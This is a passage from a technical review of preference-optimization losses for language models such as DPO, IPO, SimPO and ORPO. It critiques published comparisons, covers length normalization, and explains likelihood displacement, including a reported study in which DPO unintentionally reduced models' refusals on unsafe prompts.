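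They proved the first step, which is that the gradients of any pairwise loss with respect to all the scores for a prompt sum to zero. The loss therefore gives no direct incentive to shift the scores together. For pointwise losses, the sum is generally not zero. Cal-DPO is a mixed case because its loss contains DPO's pairwise term and two pointwise terms.

To test the claim about capacity, the researchers trained tiny networks, with one to eight hidden units, to rank pairs of numbers. When the data had no prompt-specific bias, all the losses were equally accurate. When they added a bias to half of the prompts, the pairwise losses were more accurate at three hidden units, but the gap disappeared above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias, as the theory requires. In the real models, the researchers found the corresponding difference at 8B but mixed results at 3B.

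The researchers proposed this mechanism after finding the gap, and designed the small experiment to test it. They have no independent measure of whether a task is easy, intermediate or hard for a given model, so the theory can fit almost any pattern of gaps. It would become testable if someone estimated the difficulty first and then predicted where the gap would appear.

### Twenty variants without tuning

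In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) draws a broader conclusion from about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. The largest experiment compares DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5B model, with five runs each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the score is accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. Because each comparison could produce a false positive, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19, giving 0.0026.

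Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, averaging 38.2% to DPO's 49.8%. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its difference from DPO was not significant (p = 0.013). Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point and recommends plain DPO.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Accuracy typically varied by about 2 points between runs of the same variant, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. An observed difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 5.5 points, to pass the threshold. The test will usually detect a true gap only if it is at least six or seven points. At this threshold, the chance of detecting a one-point gap is about 1%, not the 80% that Li states. AlphaPO averaged 8.1 points less than DPO, but the difference was not significant because AlphaPO's runs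 varied so much.

Some of the differences between the variants' averages are probably real, even with the two worst, SimPO and AlphaPO, left out. If the other 18 variants were equally good, chance would give their averages a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but the actual figure is 2.4. The experiment can't show which differences are real.

All of these calculations assume that the five runs were independent, which is doubtful. Li discovered that the software had ignored the random seed when ordering the training data, so supposedly separate runs were identical. After fixing this, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their order did not change, but DPO fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the 20-variant experiment, Li reports that 12 variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, yet lists a spread in accuracy for every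 variant. Identical models should give identical answers under Li's deterministic decoding, so the source of that spread is unclear.

The settings also limit what the experiment can show. Li used default values throughout, reasoning that most practitioners do, and argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all ran at β = 0.1, although the same β has different effects in different losses. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweeps, the best β for DPO varied from 0.003 to 0.1 depending on the model and task, and at 8B parameters the best β for SimPO was over 300 times that for DPO. Li's results show how the losses perform at default settings. They neither confirm nor refute the expectation from theory, which applies when each loss has a suitable β.

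They also come from a single training task. When Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a harder set of problems, all of them scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the averages differed by less than half a point, and no model moved more than 0.3 points from where it started. Li takes this to mean that the algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, but training had so little effect on the general benchmarks that they could hardly have shown a difference between the losses.

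### A ranking that reverses between 3B and 7B

Li's other main finding is that supervised fine-tuning did best and SimPO worst at 3B, but the two swapped places at 7B. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The scoring rule explains much more of it, since only the strict rule requires the prescribed answer format:

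| | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO leads at 7B only under the strict rule. Under the flexible rule, it falls behind DPO, IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%) and roughly ties with supervised fine-tuning. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference model helps a model learn the format. Li still recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above.

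DPO still overtakes supervised fine-tuning under both rules. Under the flexible rule, it is 1.4 points behind at 3B, which is within sampling error, and 4.7 ahead at 7B. However, the 3B model is a poor basis for a claim about scale, because it scored 62.9% under the flexible rule before training and every method in the table made it much worse. Because of the seed fault, each method probably had only one distinct run at 7B, since Li repeated the experiments only at 1.5B and 3B. These runs don't establish a reversal among the preference losses as models grow, though reversals may well occur.

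### Seventeen algorithms with tuning

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, including reinforcement learning methods, in more than 3,500 training runs on Google's Gemma 2B. They tuned each algorithm within a fixed compute budget, trying three values each for the learning rate, the KL weight and a setting specific to the method. The tasks were TL;DR summarization, with either a learned reward model or a rule based on word overlap and length, and dialogue, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

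A 7-billion-parameter model then compared the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. On summaries, DPO and IPO both won 69% of comparisons. On dialogue, DPO again won 69%, but IPO won only 51%. With the smaller, 2-billion-parameter judge, the gap was almost the same, 67% to 48%. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts and has a margin of error of six or seven points, so chance probably doesn't explain IPO's lower win rate on dialogue. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. Random errors at that rate would shrink real differences rather than create them. SLiC, the hinge-loss method, was 21 points behind DPO on summaries and 17 on dialogue.

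These gaps are the strongest evidence against the claim that tuned losses perform alike, but the implementations may not match the losses in the theory. The best settings include β = 0 for DPO on summaries and for IPO on dialogue. In the formulas given earlier, β = 0 would make DPO's loss constant and IPO's target margin infinite. Spangher and colleagues describe their β as a regularization weight, so it must play a different role from the β in those formulas. Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, while the theory of the loss family concerns a fixed dataset. The gaps show that two methods called DPO and IPO can perform very differently after some tuning, but not that the logistic and squared functions cause the difference.

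### Losses with the same optimum

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, propose another unification. Many methods, they show, make the gap between two implicit rewards match a target gap:

$$D\big[\beta\rho\;\|\;\eta\,(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2))\big]$$

Here ρ is the difference in log-ratios from the previous section, r\* is a target reward, η sets its scale, and D measures how far apart the two gaps are. D can be the squared difference between the gaps, or it can be the KL divergence between the preference probabilities obtained by applying σ to each gap. The formula becomes DPO with the KL divergence and an infinite target gap, and IPO with the squared difference and a target gap of ½.

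The NVIDIA researchers used a large reward model as the true measure of quality, much as Gao and colleagues had done. They used it to label responses to 120,000 prompts and later to score the trained models. They tuned each method on one set of 1,024 chat prompts and tested it on another, so tuning could not inflate the test scores. They also tested on the AlpacaEval prompts. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model.

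| | Llama 3 8B, chat | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 70B, chat | Llama 3 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KL distance | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared distance | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |

The first three methods are close at 8B, where each figure averages three runs. The 70B figures come from single runs. The KL-distance method had no clear advantage over DPO, even though it also learned how much better the preferred response was. DPO avoided the collapse that Azar and colleagues had predicted for unanimous labels, even though the judge here always preferred the response with the higher reward. Sun and colleagues chose the checkpoint to test by validation score, which probably protected DPO from training for too long.

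Comparing the squared and KL distances tests the theory better. Both reach zero only when the implicit reward gaps equal the target gaps, so the two losses share an optimum if the network can represent it. Yet the squared distance finished 6 to 10 points behind, even with tuning and an exact reward. Agarwal and colleagues' curvature bound might suggest the opposite result, since the squared loss has the better guarantee of reaching its optimum. The squared distance may have done worse because it gives heavy weight to matching large reward gaps exactly. The KL distance is barely affected by whether a gap is 5 or 7, because the better response is almost certain to win either way. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation or run IPO itself.

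### How close the tuned losses were

Among the losses in Tang and colleagues' family, researchers have compared DPO and IPO most often:

| Comparison | Tuned | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, TL;DR, 3B | Yes | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Yes | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Yes | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Math, 7B | Yes | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| Math, 14B | Yes | 32.8 | 32.3 |
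| Spangher and colleagues, TL;DR, 2B | Yes | 69 | 69 |
| Dialogue, 2B | Yes | 69 | 51 |
| Li, GSM8K, 1.5B | No | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| GSM8K, 7B | No | 83.9 | 81.4 |

In six of the seven tuned comparisons, the two losses are within 1.5 points. Tang and colleagues published their argument in 2024, before these experiments appeared, so it counts as a successful prediction, though the dialogue result is an unexplained exception. The prediction is about losses that use only the winner's label and can stop at moderate margins. It doesn't extend to every squared loss, as Sun and colleagues' results show. SimPO and ORPO were also close to DPO after tuning, but they use different scores, and the argument doesn't cover them.

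None of the unifications predicted the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. Tang and colleagues' framework contains only functions of the margin, so it has no pointwise losses to rank. Sun and colleagues' framework also works with reward gaps. The categories Raheja and Pochhi use to sort methods don't separate the two types either. The nearest precedent Gorbatovski and colleagues cite comes from search-ranking research, where pairwise losses often did better for reasons still under study.

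KTO also scores each response separately, so its results provide some independent support for the gap. After tuning, it finished behind DPO by 10 and 12 points in Spangher and colleagues' two tasks. It also trailed in all four of Sun and colleagues' tests, by 5 to 9 points at 8B and by 13 or 14 at 70B. The larger deficit at 70B is evidence against the capacity explanation, which implies that a large enough model should close the gap, unless 70B was still too small for the task. KTO also differs from DPO in other ways, so these results are weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the type of loss.

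## Length normalization and training without a reference model

SimPO and ORPO performed nearly as well as DPO after Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned them, but neither loss follows from the KL-penalized objective. Both drop the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token, whereas DPO sums over all tokens.

### The SimPO loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed this loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

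$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)\Big],\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, makes a(y) the average per token. β scales these averages and no longer sets the strength of any penalty. With the target margin γ, the loss when the preferred response leads by exactly γ equals the DPO loss for a tie. Leaving out the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

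Meng and colleagues argue that training should directly optimize average log-probability because it is the quantity that guides generation. DPO doesn't optimize it directly, and among the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the model gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability almost half the time. The argument is only a heuristic, though. Beam search compares candidates by their average log-probability, but ordinary sampling, which Meng and colleagues used for AlpacaEval 2, picks one token at a time without computing that average.

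### Where SimPO leaves the derivation

DPO's derivation requires the term β log Z(x) to be the same for both responses, so that it cancels. Dropping the reference model does not by itself break this argument. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, as in the approach that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines, and the same algebra gives a reward of β log π plus a constant. The optimum changes because the objective no longer keeps the model near its starting point, but the derivation is still exact for the new optimum.

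Dividing by length does break the argument. The leftover term becomes β log Z(x)/|y|, which differs between responses of different lengths and so doesn't cancel. Without the margin, and with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, SimPO's optimum is instead

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,(r(x,y)-c(x))}{\beta}\right)$$

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example with β = 1, this gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 if each response is one token long, and 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867 if each is two tokens long. RLHF's optimum is 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 in both cases.

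The margin also departs from the Bradley-Terry model. With γ = 1, two equally good responses would each have a 27% chance of beating the other, though the two chances should add up to 100%. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, the loss is minimized at a reward gap of 1.65, instead of the 1 that Bradley-Terry gives, so it exaggerates the preference.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reinterprets SimPO's margin as an implicit reference model. If the reference policy gives every preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than its rejected partner, always by the same amount, then SimPO is a length-normalized version of DPO. But such a policy would already rank every training pair correctly, and it can't exist if two annotators disagree about the same pair. The reinterpretation is therefore more a change of notation than a reason to expect SimPO to work.

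Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO needs a more rigorous theory. Although SimPO trains without a reference model, they found that the trained model stayed fairly close to the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They warn that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its responses degenerate.

### The ORPO loss

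Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a problem in supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model only on preferred responses, the rejected responses became more likely too. They therefore added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right],\qquad p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

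The first term of ORPO's loss trains the model to imitate preferred responses. The second compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, computing each from p, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The derivation does not cover ORPO because ORPO starts from neither a reward nor a reference model. ORPO's optimum is a compromise between imitation and contrast that depends on λ.

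According to Zhao and colleagues, ORPO's second term behaves approximately like a length-normalized DPO loss without a reference model, with 1/(1 − p_l) in place of β. This factor is 2 when the rejected response's tokens have an average probability of 0.5, and 10 when the average is 0.9. Developers can't adjust it, because λ only sets the weight of the whole term relative to the imitation term. This may be why ORPO improved when Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a tunable β.

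The original evidence for ORPO was modest. A Mistral 7B model trained with it won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr β, a DPO-trained Mistral, each with a standard error of about one point. ORPO led the researchers' own DPO baselines by more, but those baselines had largely failed. One scored 0.8%, and another produced output that the researchers couldn't evaluate. When Meng and colleagues tuned both methods, starting from the same fine-tuned models, ORPO trailed DPO in all four settings, by 0.4 to 11.8 points after length control.

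### How a sum over tokens can favour long responses

Without a reference model, comparing responses by total log-probability puts long ones at a disadvantage, which training then overcorrects. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens and a rejected one has 100, both with an average log-probability of −1 per token. Their totals are −200 and −100. To rank the preferred response first without changing the rejected one's total, the model must raise the preferred response's average above −0.5, which makes long text much more probable in general.

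At the start of training, DPO's log-ratios avoid this problem because they are zero for responses of any length. But small per-token changes add up as training proceeds. Suppose the preferred response has 500 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The log-ratios become 25 and 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. If the loss used per-token averages, both scores would rise equally and the loss would not change.

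With unlimited data and exact optimization, this shortcut would do no harm. Pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response would correct it, and if annotators do prefer long responses, optimizing the objective should produce longer output. But Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO-trained models wrote responses longer than both the preferred and the rejected ones. This length bias suggests limited data or incomplete training.

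Meng and colleagues report experiments that support this account. They added length normalization to DPO while keeping the reference model. On a dataset with a strong length bias, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost matching SimPO's 21.5%. On a dataset whose preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths, the same change lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached 32.1%. Length normalization can therefore explain nearly all of SimPO's advantage in the first case and none of it in the second.

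Removing length normalization from SimPO lowered the rate in both cases, to 11.9% and 19.1%. The models produced long, repetitive text, though in the second case their AlpacaEval responses were slightly shorter on average. Removing only the margin lowered the rate less, by 4.7 and 1.2 points.

### SimPO's gains and the judges' taste for length

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting either from a model they fine-tuned ("base") or from the developer's released chat model ("instruct"). The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points, and compares the average length of the two models' responses. The last two rows come from Zhao and colleagues' comparison on the same Llama chat model.

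| Setting | Raw lead | Length-controlled lead | SimPO's length relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 8.3 | 6.4 | +26% |
| Mistral, instruct | 9.9 | 5.3 | +21% |
| Llama 3, base | 4.8 | 3.8 | +13% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 2.6 | 4.4 | −3% |
| Llama 3, instruct, better labels | 0.0 | 5.5 | −11% |
| Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | 3.8 | 10.0 | −13% |
| Zhao and colleagues, three epochs | 0.6 | 4.8 | −19% |

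The raw score exaggerated SimPO's lead over DPO where SimPO wrote more, and hid some or all of it where SimPO wrote less. The results also depend on the judge. With a judge built on Llama 3 70B, after three epochs (passes through the data), DPO led by 1.7 points on the raw score, but SimPO led by 0.8 points after length control. On Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, another reference-free method, CPO, scored 22.6% to SimPO's 21.0% on the Mistral chat model. Meng and colleagues note that CPO's responses were about 50% longer.

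The tuning favoured SimPO in these results, which made it look like a clear advance in 2024. Meng and colleagues' search ranges allowed 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. They also found that the gap between the methods narrowed with a strong starting model and better preference labels. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO led DPO by 72.4% to 67.8% after length control, but by only 59.1% to 58.9% on Arena-Hard.

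The chat scores also don't reflect losses on other tasks. The Llama model with the best SimPO chat score, 53.7%, fell from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K. Halving the learning rate kept GSM8K accuracy at 77.0% but lowered the chat score to 44.6%. The missing reference model is probably not the cause, because DPO, which uses one, lost about as much arithmetic accuracy from the same starting point. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to SimPO recovered some of the accuracy but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points.

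### Later tests of the separate parts

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO across wide ranges of settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the responses with an existing reward model. The table shows each method's best results.

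| | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, relative to DPO | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length, in tokens | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

In direct comparisons, SimPO narrowly beat both DPO (51.1% to 47.5%) and length-normalized DPO (51.1% to 46.4%); the remaining comparisons were ties. The experiment capped responses at 256 tokens, so it may understate length effects.

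Per token, SimPO moved about as far from its starting point as DPO did, as the last row shows, and only length-normalized DPO moved less. Ahrabian and colleagues report a lower KL divergence for SimPO, but they summed it over tokens, so shorter responses automatically reduce it. The lower total is therefore not good evidence that a model can stay closer to its starting point without a reference model than with one.

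The methods differed more in quality when they weren't at their best settings. DPO's quality dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while that of the two length-normalized methods dropped less. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that a developer who can do only a few runs is more likely to get a good model with length normalization. This conclusion depends partly on the ranges of settings they searched, since many of the DPO runs barely improved on the fine-tuned model.

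They also justify dividing by length on the grounds that the variance of DPO's log-ratio grows as responses get longer. But if tokens varied independently, the standard deviation of the total log-ratio would be twice as large for a 400-token response as for a 100-token one, and that of the average would be half as large. Dividing by length would then overcorrect, so the variance argument supports some adjustment for length, but not this one.

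Zhao and colleagues separated the proposed improvements to DPO into seven components and tested six by adding them to DPO one at a time, using the Llama 3 8B chat model. Only length normalization clearly helped. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and shortened responses by about 10%. It raised the average win rate across two judges, with and without length control, by 1.8 points, while no other component raised it by more than 0.2. Replacing DPO's logistic function with IPO's squared loss lowered this average by 1.2 points, and adding a SimPO-style margin lowered it by 0.7.

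Zhao and colleagues did better by keeping length normalization and blending the reference model with SimPO's constant margin, which raised the win rate from 44.3% to 47.5%. Their full method, RainbowPO, also rescales each pair by a measure of its uncertainty, and it reached 51.7%. Removing length normalization from RainbowPO lowered the win rate by 6.0 points, more than removing either of the other components. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used benchmark performance to choose both components and settings.

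SimPO scored 48.4% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 4.1 points above length-normalized DPO, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues found the two nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues tuned SimPO separately, which may explain some of this gap. The blend's success suggests that the gap also arose because the fine-tuned model was too restrictive as a reference. The shared-optimum theorems take the reference model as given, so they don't cover this possibility.

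### Why SimPO came last at 1.5B and first at 7B

Li found that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5B model but above every other method with a 7B model. Li says the DPO variants used published default settings, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, far from the values its developers used.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that SimPO strongly pushes the preferred response's log-likelihood above the rejected response's until the gap reaches γ/β. Because SimPO averages log-likelihoods over tokens, this gap is in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token.

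| Setting | β | γ | γ/β, in nats per token | Ratio of average token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3, base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3, instruct, better labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Li, all sizes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 148 |

Li's target is 6 to 42 times as large as those of Meng and colleagues. Since no token can have a probability above 1, the model can reach Li's target only by pushing the average token probability of rejected responses below 0.7%. Li's preference pairs came from the model's own answers, to which it initially assigns quite high probabilities.

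These settings also stop the loss from concentrating on pairs the model has yet to learn. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight on a pair falls from 0.73 when the gap between the responses is zero to 0.27 at one nat and almost zero at five. With Li's values, the weights at the same gaps are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.50, so the loss still gives substantial weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

A β of 0.1 is normal for DPO, which multiplies β by a sum over the response's tokens. SimPO multiplies β by a per-token average, so the equivalent value for a 200-token response would be 20. PyTorch's documentation for its SimPO loss gives a default of 2.0 and a typical range of 2.0 to 2.5.

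Li's 1.5B result therefore tests SimPO with poor settings and doesn't show that a tuned SimPO would fail. Answer format doesn't explain the deficit at 1.5B, because SimPO also trailed under the flexible scoring rule, but its lead at 7B depended on the strict rule. A loss that keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers may amplify any consistent difference between them, including format, but Li did not test this. Better settings might not put SimPO ahead on arithmetic, since it was 1.3 points behind DPO on math in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned 14B comparison.

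*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best γ varied considerably between models, and proposed the loss p_l − p_w, which has neither β nor γ and uses the same geometric means as ORPO. This loss pushes down the probability of a rejected response in proportion to p_l, so the push weakens as the response becomes unlikely. Xiao and colleagues prove that the loss minimizes total variation distance, a measure of difference between distributions that is less sensitive than KL divergence to very small probabilities. They report gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2, though these results, like SimPO's original ones, come from the method's own developers.

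## What DPO training does before it reaches its optimum

The theoretical link between RLHF and DPO applies once both have been fully optimized. Developers usually stop a DPO run after a few passes through the data, and the best checkpoint often comes even earlier, so the result depends on the path gradient descent takes.

### A gradient that controls only the gap

Differentiating the DPO loss gives

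$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where m is the pair's margin in implicit reward. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at the start, when every margin is zero, and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or narrowly.

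A DPO step can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, because both depend on the same weights. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, a small step on one pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, and the rejected response's in proportion to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖². The gap between them changes in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the loss falls. But if the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l is longer, g_w·g_l can exceed ‖g_w‖². The preferred response's log-probability then falls, the rejected response's falls further, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

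Suppose a model can answer a question with No, Never or Yes, and training can change only one number, h. Since Never is a stronger form of No, h multiplies the probabilities of No, Never and Yes by e^(−h), e^(−2h) and e^h before rescaling. Annotators prefer No to Never, and β = 1. The only way to widen the gap between No and Never is to raise h:

| h | No | Never | Yes | Loss on the pair | KL from the reference model |
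|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.076 | 0.510 | 0.313 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.007 | 0.895 | 0.127 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.049 | 2.20 |

The loss falls at every step while the model moves towards the opposite answer. This would happen even with noisy labels. If the true reward gap between No and Never is 1, training stops at h = 1, where the gap is correct but Yes is already the most likely answer.

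A preferred response can also lose probability for good reasons. In the three-response example used earlier, annotators prefer B to A, yet B's probability falls from 0.300 under the reference model to 0.292 at the true optimum, because C, which is even better, gains so much. The problem in the No and Never case is where the lost probability went.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call the effect benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Several groups had already noticed it in training runs and attributed it to limited model capacity, responses with many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning stage.

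To rule out most of these causes, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, and they did separate DPO runs for ten randomly chosen prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless. The effect also appeared without fine-tuning first and with IPO, whose loss caps the margin.

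Their theory explains why similar answers are dangerous. A language model scores each next token by multiplying a hidden vector, which summarizes the text so far, by that token's own vector. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability falls faster the more its vector overlaps with the rejected token's. The tokens whose vectors align most with the preferred vector minus the rejected one gain the most probability. In the example above, the vectors of No, Never and Yes are the numbers −1, −2 and 1. Subtracting Never from No gives 1, which is the vector of Yes.

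For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues measure the risk of displacement by

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

where CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. This has the same form as the condition on g_w and g_l, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could set them freely, and assumes a very small learning rate. The score also replaces a set of coefficients with ones, because the researchers found them to be mostly positive in real models.

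Because of these simplifications, the theory needed an experimental test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by their CHES scores and trained separate models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Training on low-scoring pairs raised the probability of the preferred responses, while training on higher-scoring pairs lowered it, and by more as the score increased. Two other measures of similarity, including the edit distance between the responses, did not predict the losses. Length may explain part of the score's success, since high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses.

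In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as preferred. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and in those cases a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so an ordinary trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

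DPO-Positive, a remedy Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the model when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues tested a similar method, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO. It prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. The drop returned when they kept much more than 15% of the pairs. Pairs with clearly different responses, such as a refusal and a compliant answer, mostly had low scores.

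Researchers observed displacement in training runs before they explained it theoretically, even though the gradient shows that it is possible. The ranking by CHES score, however, is a prediction, because Razin and colleagues derived the score before testing it on new runs. The ranking doesn't imply that every DPO model has been damaged. Razin and colleagues cite DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

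### Why β does not limit drift during training

If the data connect all the responses, β controls the distance from the reference model at the optimum exactly as it does in RLHF. During training, β controls that distance less tightly because the loss constrains only the responses in the dataset. With plain gradient descent, a larger β even makes the first steps bigger, since the initial gradient is proportional to β. It limits the model's movement away from the reference only later, by making the gradient's σ(−m) factor shrink sooner.

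For a known reward, any model scores β KL(π‖π\*) below the best attainable value of the RLHF objective, so a model that improves on this objective gets closer to π\*. Lowering the DPO loss doesn't guarantee this. In the No and Never table, the loss falls while the KL divergence from the reference model rises to 2.20, close to the maximum of 2.30 for a model that always outputs Yes. If a model drifted this way during PPO training, it would sample Yes more and more often, and each sample would incur a penalty.

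Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, propose to fix this as PPO does, by limiting how much each response's probability can count as having changed since a recent snapshot of the model. They also add an explicit KL penalty. On models of up to 1 billion parameters, they report that KL divergence grows much less over repeated passes through the data. Their theorem bounds the total change in each round, but it assumes that the limit holds for every response in the dataset and that these are the only responses that matter. In the example, Yes, No and Never are the only possible answers, so a limit on No and Never would also restrain Yes. With real text, the responses in a dataset have almost no probability in total, so most of the distribution can change without affecting them.

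### Overoptimization without a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization under PPO and best-of-n in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed in 2024 that DPO, IPO and SLiC also overoptimize, with quality rising and then falling as described earlier. This was not obvious in advance, because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, drifted furthest at a given β, and its quality began to decline almost immediately.

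Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fits these runs, but a quadratic like the one they used for best-of-n fits about equally well. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show whether DPO resembles PPO or best-of-n.

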